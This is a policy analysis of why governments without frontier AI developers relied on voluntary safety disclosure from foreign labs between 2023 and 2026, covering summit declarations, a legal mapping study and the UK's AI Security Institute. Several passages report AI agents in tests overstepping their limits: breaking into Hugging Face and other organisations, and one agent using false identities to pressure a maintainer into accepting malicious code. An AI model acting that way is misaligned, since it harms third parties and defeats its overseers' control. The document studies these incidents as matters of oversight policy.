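# Why middle powers relied on voluntary disclosure from foreign AI labs, 2023 to 2026

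## What could be demanded, and why demands might stay soft

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A handful of companies, almost all American or Chinese, train such models, and people in nearly every country use them. Before releasing a model, the developer usually tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade human supervision. Between 2023 and 2026, most governments without a frontier developer of their own asked for the results of these tests but did not require them by law.

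Voluntary disclosure means any safety information that a developer publishes or shares without a legal duty to do so. A binding duty is one that an authority can enforce against the developer. The difference matters because a developer has a much better chance than its customers of finding out what its model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training determines a model's abilities and that every product built on the model inherits them. A bank that buys one such product cannot tell from its own use what else the model can do. In July and early August 2026, two developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Outsiders know about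 these events because the testers chose to report them. AISI counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab and colleagues define it by a state's position in the AI industry. A middle power, in their sense, hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate companies as they create models, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. By this definition, Kenya and Japan both qualify, as does the European Union when treated as a single jurisdiction.

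A country counts as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues applied this test as of 30 July 2026, using outside estimates of training compute. France and Canada are the middle powers closest to hosting one. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but on those estimates neither has crossed the threshold. One much larger training run could mean that either country no longer counts as a middle power under this test.

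The UK is a more unusual case because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, though Google has owned it since 2014. Schwab and colleagues class the UK as a middle power, which makes sense only if "the developer" means the American parent company. That reading is reasonable, since the parent makes the final decision on what it releases and to whom. But the UK still has frontier researchers and offices on its own soil, which Australia, for example, does not, so the British government has a weaker case than the Australian government for saying that the labs are out of reach.

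### Publication, access and verification

If a lab claims its new model gives a novice no real help in making a nerve agent, a government can ask for three quite different things.

A middle power can ask the lab to publish. The lab then states its claim, and perhaps describes the tests behind it, in a document that accompanies the release. The lab chooses, runs and writes up the tests itself.

A middle power can ask for an outside team to be given access to run its own tests, ideally before release. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, already do this under voluntary arrangements with developers, though Schwab and colleagues cite complaints from evaluators that access is inconsistent and that they get days when they want weeks. The kind of access matters as much as its length. A tester who sees only the customer's version, with its refusals and filters running, learns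 how well those safeguards work. The developer has to switch them off for the tester to find out what the underlying model can do.

A government can also ask for verification, in which someone checks whether the lab's claim holds. An auditor would want the original test records, proof that the model tested is the model on sale, and an assurance that nobody left out bad results. An outside team with access to the model may find a danger the lab never looked for without checking any of the published figures. Verification has limits too, because an auditor may confirm every figure from a test that was far too easy. The auditor also needs a standard to check against, and a rule that orders an audit without specifying what to examine doesn't provide one.

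### Five levels of firmness

How much a government asks for is separate from how firmly it asks. The scale below ranks demands by firmness, measured by what a lab risks if it refuses.

| Level | What the government has | What a lab risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General appeal | A speech, communiqué or guideline that urges developers to be open | Criticism, if anyone notices |
| 2. Company pledge | A public promise by named companies to publish or share something | Embarrassment, because anyone can compare the promise with the conduct |
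| 3. Negotiated access or reporting | An agreement between a public body and a lab on tests or reports | A worse relationship with that government, possibly lost business |
| 4. Legal duty with no effective penalty | A law, but with a trivial fine, no fine, or no authority able to act | A formal finding of breach |
| 5. Legal duty with substantial penalties | A law, an authority with powers, and a sanction big enough to change the lab's decision | Heavy fines or exclusion from the market |

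The line between levels four and five is the hardest to draw. For reporting serious incidents, Schwab and colleagues look for four elements: a named recipient, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They hold that a duty without all four cannot be enforced in practice. This is a little strict, because a court can decide what "without undue delay" means, but the list does help identify laws that only look like level five.

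Guidance can also be firmer than its legal form suggests. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issues AI guidance that creates no statutory duty, but banks treat it as law because they risk their licences if they ignore it. A firmer demand does not always yield more information. A lab on good terms with a testing institute may share an unreleased model at level three, while a level-four statute may produce only a two-page form.

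### How a state can bind a foreign company

Each middle power can legally set terms for companies doing business in its territory, though it cannot order a Californian company to train its models differently in California. Schwab and colleagues understate this power when they describe middle powers as governing companies they "cannot license or tax". Some governments also underestimate it. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore do not think they are in a position to exert stronger control over firms outside their jurisdiction. CERRE is a Brussels think tank that had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft for the project.

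The broadest of those terms applies to local sales. Parliament can place a duty on anyone who offers a model to customers in the country, wherever the seller is based, as the EU AI Act does. It can also place the duty on the customers, for example by forbidding banks to use a model unless its developer has supplied a test report. The lab then has to satisfy its buyers, and the regulator deals only with firms it already supervises.

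A company with no local office is awkward to regulate even when the law covers it, because nobody in the country can receive a letter or produce a document. Some laws therefore require the company to appoint a local representative, a person or firm in the country with written authority to deal with regulators on its behalf. This gives the regulator someone to contact, but nothing to seize unless the law also makes the representative liable or requires the company to keep money in the country.

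Public procurement requires no new power over the company, since the state is a customer and can set conditions on what it buys. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes conditions about the evidence a supplier must produce, which apply regardless of where the model came from, from conditions that favour domestic suppliers, which he regards as a first step towards self-defeating protectionism. A lab that doesn't care to sell to ministries can ignore procurement conditions, and on the scale above they sit nearest to level three, even when their wording is mandatory.

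### An invented case: the pre-release test report

Suppose an American lab has no office in a country but has 400,000 subscribers there, each paying $20 a month. The lab earns $96 million a year there, out of $40 billion worldwide. The country's parliament then passes a law requiring developers to give the regulator a report of their tests for dangerous capabilities thirty days before offering a new frontier model to anyone in the country.

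An American lab with no building or bank account in the country could release a model without filing the required disclosures. The regulator could write to the lab's local representative, if the law created one, and impose a fine if it got no satisfactory answer. Collecting the fine would be difficult because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. The regulator could instead restrict the lab's local business, including subscription payments through local banks, app store sales, any government contract and, finally, permission to sell.

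The maximum fine set in law therefore matters less than it seems. A lab can treat a maximum of $500,000 as a fee of about half a per cent of local revenue, which leaves the duty at level four. A maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion, exceeds twelve years of local sales, and a lab with nothing to lose in the country would sooner leave than pay. The most a country can make such a lab pay is what the local market is worth to it. A bigger market raises that limit, and so do several countries acting together. Twenty countries like this one would account for nearly 5 per cent of the lab's revenue, compared with a quarter of one per cent for one country alone.

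Excluding a lab also hurts the country that does it. The lab would lose a small share of its income, while 400,000 people and their employers would lose a tool they may have built their work around. The threat's credibility depends on which side would mind its loss more and whether both sides know this.

On the other hand, this duty would require very little of a lab, which has presumably run the tests already. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument by J. Christoph that compliance with AI law is divisible, meaning that a lab can keep the trained model identical everywhere and vary the paperwork by market, so a second set of documents costs little compared with the model. A lab that would leave a market if ordered to retrain its model might well file a report. The regulator would then have the lab's own account of its tests. To check it, the regulator would also need the power to see the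 records or test the model, and people able to use that power.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

If a modest duty was legally possible and cheap to comply with, why did so many governments stop short of imposing one? Some would say they were right to. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* urges AI safety advocates in these countries to shift their focus from global governance to national interests. Whether the governments were wise to hold back is a separate question from why they did, for which there are five main possible explanations.

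The most obvious explanation for soft demands is dependence on American firms and computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent, and describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. Their main example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), calls dependence on the two countries' technology unavoidable. If dependence explains the softness, demands should be softest where reliance is greatest,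 and firmer where a government has a fallback, such as a domestic developer or a downloadable model that it can run on its own machines. Officials' statements should also mention the risk of losing access. Dependence can explain decisions made in 2023 or 2024 only if officials already feared losing access then, well before the June 2026 order.

Hope of investment is a different motive. The government fears missing out on something it does not yet have, such as a data centre, a research office or a partnership with a ministry. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that the race in which middle powers can compete is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. A government that agrees will want the labs as partners. If this explanation is right, demands should soften around particular deals, before an announcement or soon after it, and the ministry courting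 the labs should also be the one drafting AI regulation. A government that expects no deal should have less reason to hold back.

Of the possible explanations for soft demands, alignment with American policy after 2025 gives the most specific prediction about timing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 played down safety regulation, and according to CERRE, any international cooperation now has to follow American priorities. Chatham House lists aligning with one of the AI superpowers among four strategies open to middle powers. If governments softened their demands to align with Washington, they should have planned binding rules before January 2025, then delayed them, weakened them or described them in different terms. Demands that were already soft in 2023, when the American administration was itself worried about AI safety, would need another explanation.

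A government might also see no point in demanding what it cannot use. It needs specialists to interpret a technical test report, and more specialists, secure computers and substantial funding to test an unreleased model. If weak capacity was the obstacle, countries with a well-staffed testing institute should demand more than countries without one, and a country that builds such an institute should make firmer demands afterwards. A government that could make good use of access but still relied on the labs' goodwill to get it would be evidence against this explanation.

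Middle powers fear seeming protectionist because, by definition, they have no frontier developers of their own. A duty limited to frontier developers therefore falls only on foreign companies, and nearly all of the likely targets are American. Such a duty can look like a trade barrier whatever its purpose. Lowering the threshold to include domestic companies removes that appearance but creates the problem CERRE describes, in which extra regulation sets small local firms further behind their large foreign rivals. A government in this position can be expected to prefer origin-neutral rules, such as asking every supplier for the same evidence, to a duty that covers only four or five foreign companies. It can also be expected to justify its rules in trade terms and to retreat when a trading partner complains.

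These motives can operate together, and a minister may have felt all of them without mentioning any. In four rival explanations, pressure from American companies or Washington plays little part. A government may have relied on disclosure that the EU and California already require, as Switzerland appears to do with EU law. In that case, its officials would likely cite those laws and its restraint would likely date from their passage. A government may instead have been willing to legislate but not alone, and it would then likely have pushed for common rules abroad while it waited at home. Binding rules may also have failed because of timing, such as an election or a crowded legislative session, and a government that still wanted them would likely have reintroduced them. Finally, ministers may have sincerely preferred flexible rules, in which case they would likely have treated domestic AI companies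 just as lightly and stated that preference before any foreign pressure began.

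## How firm the demands were, 2023 to 2026

Middle powers made many of their demands on frontier developers jointly, in texts that governments negotiated around summits. These texts are easy to compare because each time the drafters had to decide whom to address, which verb to use, and whether refusing would have consequences.

The G7 countries adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Days later, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in England. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies signed a set of commitments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code in February 2025, the same month as the Paris summit. The New Delhi summit followed a year later.

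| Text | Who should act | Operative verb | Consequence of refusal | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Organisations developing advanced AI | G7 governments "call on" them to follow the code | None | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | All relevant actors, frontier developers above all | Governments "encourage" openness about plans for handling dangerous capabilities | None | 1 |
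| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | The companies that signed | Companies "commit" to publish a safety framework | Embarrassment | 2 |
| OECD reporting framework (2025) | Organisations applying the Hiroshima code | The OECD invites them to answer a public questionnaire | None for those that stay out | 1, or 2 for companies that take part |
| Paris statement (2025) | The governments that signed | Governments "note" earlier voluntary commitments | None | No demand on developers |
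| New Delhi declaration (2026) | The governments that signed | Governments recognise the importance of voluntary measures by industry | None | No demand on developers |

None of these demands rose above level two. But the G7 governments presented the Hiroshima code as something for companies to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules, so in 2023 there was some expectation that law would replace the voluntary approach.

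Alignment with the Trump administration cannot fully explain why demands were soft, since they were already soft in 2023, when the previous American administration itself signed the Bletchley Declaration.

### What the Seoul pledge produced

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and four more joined later. Before the Paris summit, each promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

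In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, though this was the easiest part of what they had promised, and the commitments gave governments no way to respond. The twelve did include the largest American developers, so the pledge led the most important labs to publish documents.

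But a framework is a plan, and the company that writes it sets the thresholds. The signatories also kept the right to withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. METR's count therefore shows only how many companies published a framework. Nobody in Seoul had negotiated a way to verify that a lab followed its framework.

The Paris summit was the obvious occasion to ask for more, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the organisers moved the focus from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. In the final statement, as published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, the participants commend the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Noting a commitment is weaker than welcoming it, and much weaker than asking whether anyone kept it. A column in the Deccan Herald argued that the summit should have turned those commitments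 into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results.

Sixty-one countries signed at first, including China, France and India, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The UK did not sign, and neither did the United States, even though the text made no demands on developers.

### The call of September 2026

The firmest language in any of the joint texts came nineteen months later. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Twenty-two people signed at launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. (Press reports gave slightly different totals.)

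The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses some capability threshold.

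The leaders used the word "mandatory" in a request to companies. A company can make a test mandatory for its own staff, but only a legislature, or a regulator acting under a law, can make it mandatory for the company. A promise to require testing by law would have belonged in the leaders' request to governments, but that request contains none. No signatory undertook to introduce a bill, give a regulator new powers or keep an untested model off the market. The call is at level one on the five-level scale.

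Some press coverage made the call sound firmer than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) is closer to the text and notes that the call is not itself binding regulation, creates no mandatory global testing regime and does not specify the capability thresholds.

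One can defend the leaders by arguing that a one-page statement, open to any country, should not commit a parliament. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave a similar reason in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, saying that the risks cross borders, that effective safeguards need international cooperation, and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries. On this view, the call was a first step, and demanding immediate legislation would have made that step harder for many governments to take.

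Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thought the call was a step in the wrong direction. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and computer-crime laws. His complaint is fair against the European Commission, which signed the call and had a law to enforce, but weaker against Canada or Kenya, which had no comparable law.

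### Who stayed out, and what followed

All seven G7 governments had endorsed the Hiroshima code, but only two of them, Canada and Germany, were on the September launch list. The UK, France, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States and China were not on it.

Lack of expertise does not explain why the first four middle powers on that list did not sign, since Schwab and colleagues find a public safety or evaluation institute in each. Not signing also does not prove that a government opposed the idea, because a government with its own plan may prefer not to sign someone else's. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. France had its own declaration seven weeks later.

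Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. In late October, Norwegian Prime Minister Støre and Finnish President Stubb held a video meeting of leaders to discuss what to do next. After the meeting, Wong proposed a pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI incidents, including near misses. He modelled it on aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes.

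A pilot would be voluntary, but it could cover near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires reporting them. On this one point, then, a middle power was asking for information that neither law required.

On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pressed for something firmer. They called for an international body to oversee containment standards and a registry of serious incidents, and argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her own president had signed the September call. Her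 position is compatible with that call if it was aimed at other jurisdictions' laws, though the leaders didn't put it that way.

Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway's government will follow up the call by making frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027.

The most substantial sequel was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which President Macron launched on 9 November. It cites the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the September call as groundwork. This time companies signed alongside governments. The ten companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Only six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands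 and Bahrain. All but France had been on the September launch list.

The companies' promises were more specific than those in most earlier texts. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to inform the public about capabilities, limitations and known risks, enable qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and set up ways of shutting the models down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats in one public repository. If they do, anyone will be able to compare two labs' results, which is difficult when each lab designs its own report.

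The governments promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders. In many countries that would require legislation. This was the closest the signatories of any of these texts came to promising a law, but it concerns liability after harm has occurred, whereas the September call was about testing before release.

The Paris Call belongs at level two. The French group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or system of sanctions in the official communiqué. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the six that signed. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring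 models.

### What governments had put into law

Joint texts show what governments were willing to say together. The best source for what each had enacted at home is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers nineteen countries and the EU. They closed it on 30 July 2026, less than eight weeks before the September call, so it shows fairly exactly which rules several signatories had when they signed.

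Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators from 8 June to the cut-off. They didn't accept news reports or summaries as sources. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such models. Loss of control over an AI system always counted as such a risk, as did help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers found 101 qualifying documents, from statutes to strategy papers.

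The researchers then extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a confirmed absence. South Africa, for example, had no provisions on any of the four subjects. Its government had withdrawn a draft national AI policy in April 2026.

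Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Not all of those binding provisions applied to AI developers. One Brazilian resolution, for instance, governs how courts use AI.

The figures for evaluation, which are the most relevant to the September call, are much lower. Schwab and colleagues found six of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in binding law, or about 4 per cent. Only two of the six apply to the company that built the model. One is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act on AI.

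That second provision conflicts with the study's best-known finding. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their detailed findings they count the Korean article as imposing one. Nobody on the team had an adequate command of Korean, and they relied on AI-assisted translation checked by outside experts. A more cautious claim still holds, which is that among the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates models, only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

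Outside binding law, governments had mostly left testing to the companies. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment, while thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. Most of those that call for safety tests don't specify the test or what would count as failing it. Only two provisions in the collection, one in the EU's code of practice and one in a British document, provide for testing how much a model adds to what a user could already do. Such a test is needed to judge how much a model would help a novice make a nerve agent.

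Reporting requirements were also weak. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the result with a named authority. A developer could comply fully with most of the others without telling the government anything.

Governments were more willing to take on work themselves. Thirty evaluation provisions place the duty on a national authority, and twenty-three set up institutes, testing programmes or toolkits without requiring anyone to use them. Singapore has published detailed methods for testing AI applications, and India has issued guidelines, but neither obliges a developer to apply them.

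Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted bills that would impose binding evaluation duties, but none had passed by the cut-off. Chile's had been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to go further in its present form. Academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. Schwab and colleagues do not report either expert mentioning American pressure. This is a small piece of evidence that AI bills can stall for the same domestic reasons as other bills.

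### How far to trust the figures

The study is a working paper, and its authors were still inviting comments and revising the data. They used AI models to extract much of the material. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest. They should have caught most missing laws, but perhaps not every misread clause.

The 22 per cent also depends on how the researchers counted. By default they created one record for each section of a document, so a ministry that spreads its advice over thirty short sections adds more to the total than a parliament that puts one severe duty in a single article. The figure shows that most of the written material was advisory, but it doesn't measure how much pressure a developer felt.

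Schwab and colleagues made two exclusions that probably affect the binding share in opposite directions. They left out voluntary company commitments, such as those made in Seoul, and including them would have lowered the share further. They also left out defence and national security, where governments often work through unpublished documents, so the study would have missed any firm but secret agreement between a government and a lab.

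The researchers also did not observe what happens in practice. A Japanese interviewee told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If that is right, some of what they class as soft law was more binding than it looks, particularly for firms with a local business to protect. The EU's strong showing is also partly due to the researchers building their categories partly from the EU AI Act. These problems don't undermine the finding on evaluation, because the gap there is too wide for a few misclassified provisions to close.

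### From 2023 to 2026: what states signed and what they enacted

The joint texts became firmer, then softer, then firmer again. They moved from appeals in 2023 to company pledges in 2024. In the statements of 2025 and early 2026, governments merely acknowledged that voluntary measures existed. The language became firmer again in the autumn of 2026, and companies made new pledges. At their firmest, in November 2026, the demands were as firm as in May 2024, although the new pledges were more detailed and came from fewer of the leading labs.

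In 2023 almost all middle powers relied on voluntary measures, but over the next three years their laws diverged. The only two binding evaluation provisions that reach developers came after the first summits, the EU's in 2024 and South Korea's in 2025. Elsewhere, plans for binding law often failed. A Canadian bill lapsed, the Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails, and Britain did not pass a law that its ministers had promised.

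Eight of the twenty countries that signed the September call at launch are EU members, where the AI Act already made testing of the most capable models mandatory. The EU's rules do not require independent evaluation, as Schwab and colleagues point out. The other twelve countries, as far as the mapping covers them, were asking for something they had not required at home.

| September signatory in the mapping | Rules on evaluating models, 30 July 2026 | Any provision on reporting serious incidents? |
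|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding on developers of the most capable models | Yes, binding |
| Germany | EU law applies | Yes, through EU law |
| Australia | Mostly guidance and conditions on government use | Yes |
| Canada | Public institute tests by agreement | No |
| Kenya | Draft bill, nothing binding | Yes, but not binding |
| Singapore | Published methods that nobody has to apply | Yes |
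| United Arab Emirates | Mainly supervisory guidance for banks and a certification scheme in one free zone | No |
| South Africa | None | No |

Signing the call was a poor guide to what a government had done at home. Canada, the Emirates and South Africa called for governments to share reports of serious incidents but had no provision of their own, even an advisory one, for receiving them. South Korea, which had a binding law on AI developers, was not on the launch list.

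Signing the call carried some diplomatic risk. President Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and the leaders of twenty countries still signed a demand he was likely to dislike. That is evidence against the idea that fear of Washington kept middle powers silent by September 2026. It is weaker evidence on whether they were afraid to legislate, since a law would have imposed costs on American companies and the call imposed none.

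A willingness to bind the labs, but not to do it alone, would also explain the gap. The proposals for common standards and an international institution fit that explanation, as does Wong's emphasis on building common ground. But a government in that position could have promised to write the common standards into its own law once enough others had agreed to do the same. That promise would not have required any country to act first, and none of the leaders who signed in September made it.

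## United Kingdom: a promised law and voluntary testing

The British government did not join the September 2026 call, but Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election had promised a measure that the signatories left out, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and on 17 July the new government set out its plans in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of Parliament. The promise was weaker by then. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and they did not name a bill.

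In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a law would come within the next year and would make the labs' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. It would have been a modest law, since the largest labs had already agreed to let AISI test their models before release. Its main effect would have been to stop them from withdrawing from those agreements.

No bill followed. Kyle told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that "losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems" would be catastrophic, and the government repeated its commitment at London Tech Week that June. But when Kyle left the job in September 2025, the government had apparently not even published a consultation, and AISI still had no statutory powers, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* pointed out.

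### Why the bill stalled

The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The sources said the government had meant to publish it before Christmas. Publicly, the government said it was still refining its proposals and would consult on them in due course. Unnamed sources are weak evidence about motive, because someone who dislikes a delay may blame it on the least popular cause. Still, the timing fits their account, since Kyle was promising a law in November 2024 and it had slipped by about half a year within weeks of Trump's inauguration.

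The delay also had a domestic cause. By June 2025 Kyle wanted a larger bill covering copyright as well as safety, and he put it off until the next session of Parliament. Musicians, writers and much of the House of Lords were then fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. Tying the safety rules to that dispute made them harder to pass, regardless of the US government's position.

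Lack of parliamentary time is a poorer excuse. The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services, in the same King's Speech. It introduced that bill on 12 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to Parliament*. Within sixteen months, then, officials had drafted one technology bill from the speech and had not consulted on the other. (The comparison flatters the cyber bill a little, because it amends regulations from 2018 and its drafters had something to start from.)

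Voters weren't the obstacle either. In YouGov polling that City AM cited, 96 per cent of people wanted audits of powerful AI systems, 90 per cent wanted developers to need approval before training frontier models, and three-quarters wanted AISI to have statutory powers. Polls like this tend to exaggerate support, because respondents don't have to give anything up. Ministers probably gave more weight to business. In a speech at the Mansion House in his last week, Kyle talked about cutting red tape and making Britain attractive to technology companies, and Barclays found that 62 per cent of executives saw Britain as a more attractive base than Europe. A minister who attributed that advantage to light regulation would have been reluctant to risk it.

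### The technology deal

In the same week as the Guardian's report, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced at the White House that Britain and the United States would start work on an economic deal centred on advanced technology. They signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum without legal force, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. At the same time, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

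| Date | The promised AI law | Dealings with Washington and the labs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Manifesto pledge, then a softer line in the King's Speech | |
| November 2024 | Kyle says a law will come within the next year | Trump wins the presidential election |
| February 2025 | The Guardian reports a delay | Britain and the US both decline to sign the Paris statement; Anthropic signs a memorandum; Starmer announces work on a deal |
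| June and July 2025 | Kyle plans a wider bill for a later session | OpenAI signs a memorandum |
| September 2025 | Still no bill or consultation | The two governments sign the technology deal |

The deal cannot have caused the delay, which began about seven months before the governments signed. The hope of a deal could have caused it, and the coincidence in February 2025 makes that plausible. But the dates do not show whether the government wanted investment or wanted to please Washington, because either motive would have led it to act in much the same way in those months. The dates also do not show that any American official asked for the delay. Proving that would require a letter or minute connecting the bill with the negotiations.

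Later events are some evidence against the idea that ministers held back an AI bill only to secure the deal. In December 2025 newspapers reported that Washington had paused work on the deal because of disagreements over trade. That pause would have given ministers less reason to delay the bill, yet Britain still had no dedicated AI law in August 2026. Ministers may have been hoping to revive the deal, though.

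### What AISI receives, and what it cannot require

Ministers relied on AISI in place of a law. AISI, which the previous Conservative government had set up in 2023, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Few governments were better able to use a lab's test results, so weak capacity does not explain why the British government did not require labs to share them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give AISI's researchers early access to new models so they can assess them before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He had an interest in presenting the arrangement favourably, and his claim excludes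 Chinese models, but nobody has identified another middle power with the same access.

AISI's own tests in July 2026 show how deep this access can go. Its researchers gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, allowed them to use the internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Agents overstepped in ten of the 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI published its findings on 4 August, so any agreement with the labs did not prevent it from publishing results they probably did not welcome.

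The technology department also signed broader, legally non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The Anthropic memorandum is largely about using the company's models in public services. The OpenAI one covers possible investment in British data centres and more sharing of technical information with AISI. So the department that was supposed to be drafting binding rules for these companies was also asking them for services and investment, which is what one would expect if the hope of investment kept the rules soft. The overlap remained in November 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was coordinating AI cooperation with Norway.

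This puts the British arrangement at level three on the five-level scale. AISI has no power to demand a model, keep one longer than the lab offers, see the lab's own test records or delay a release. In a 2024 description of its approach to testing, it wrote that it was not a regulator and took no responsibility for what developers chose to release.

Pre-release access also leaves out much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during the company's own evaluation, and Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. An agreement that lets AISI test a finished model doesn't require the lab to disclose what happened in its own tests, so a government that wants to require this needs a duty to report incidents.

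### Conditional threats in 2026

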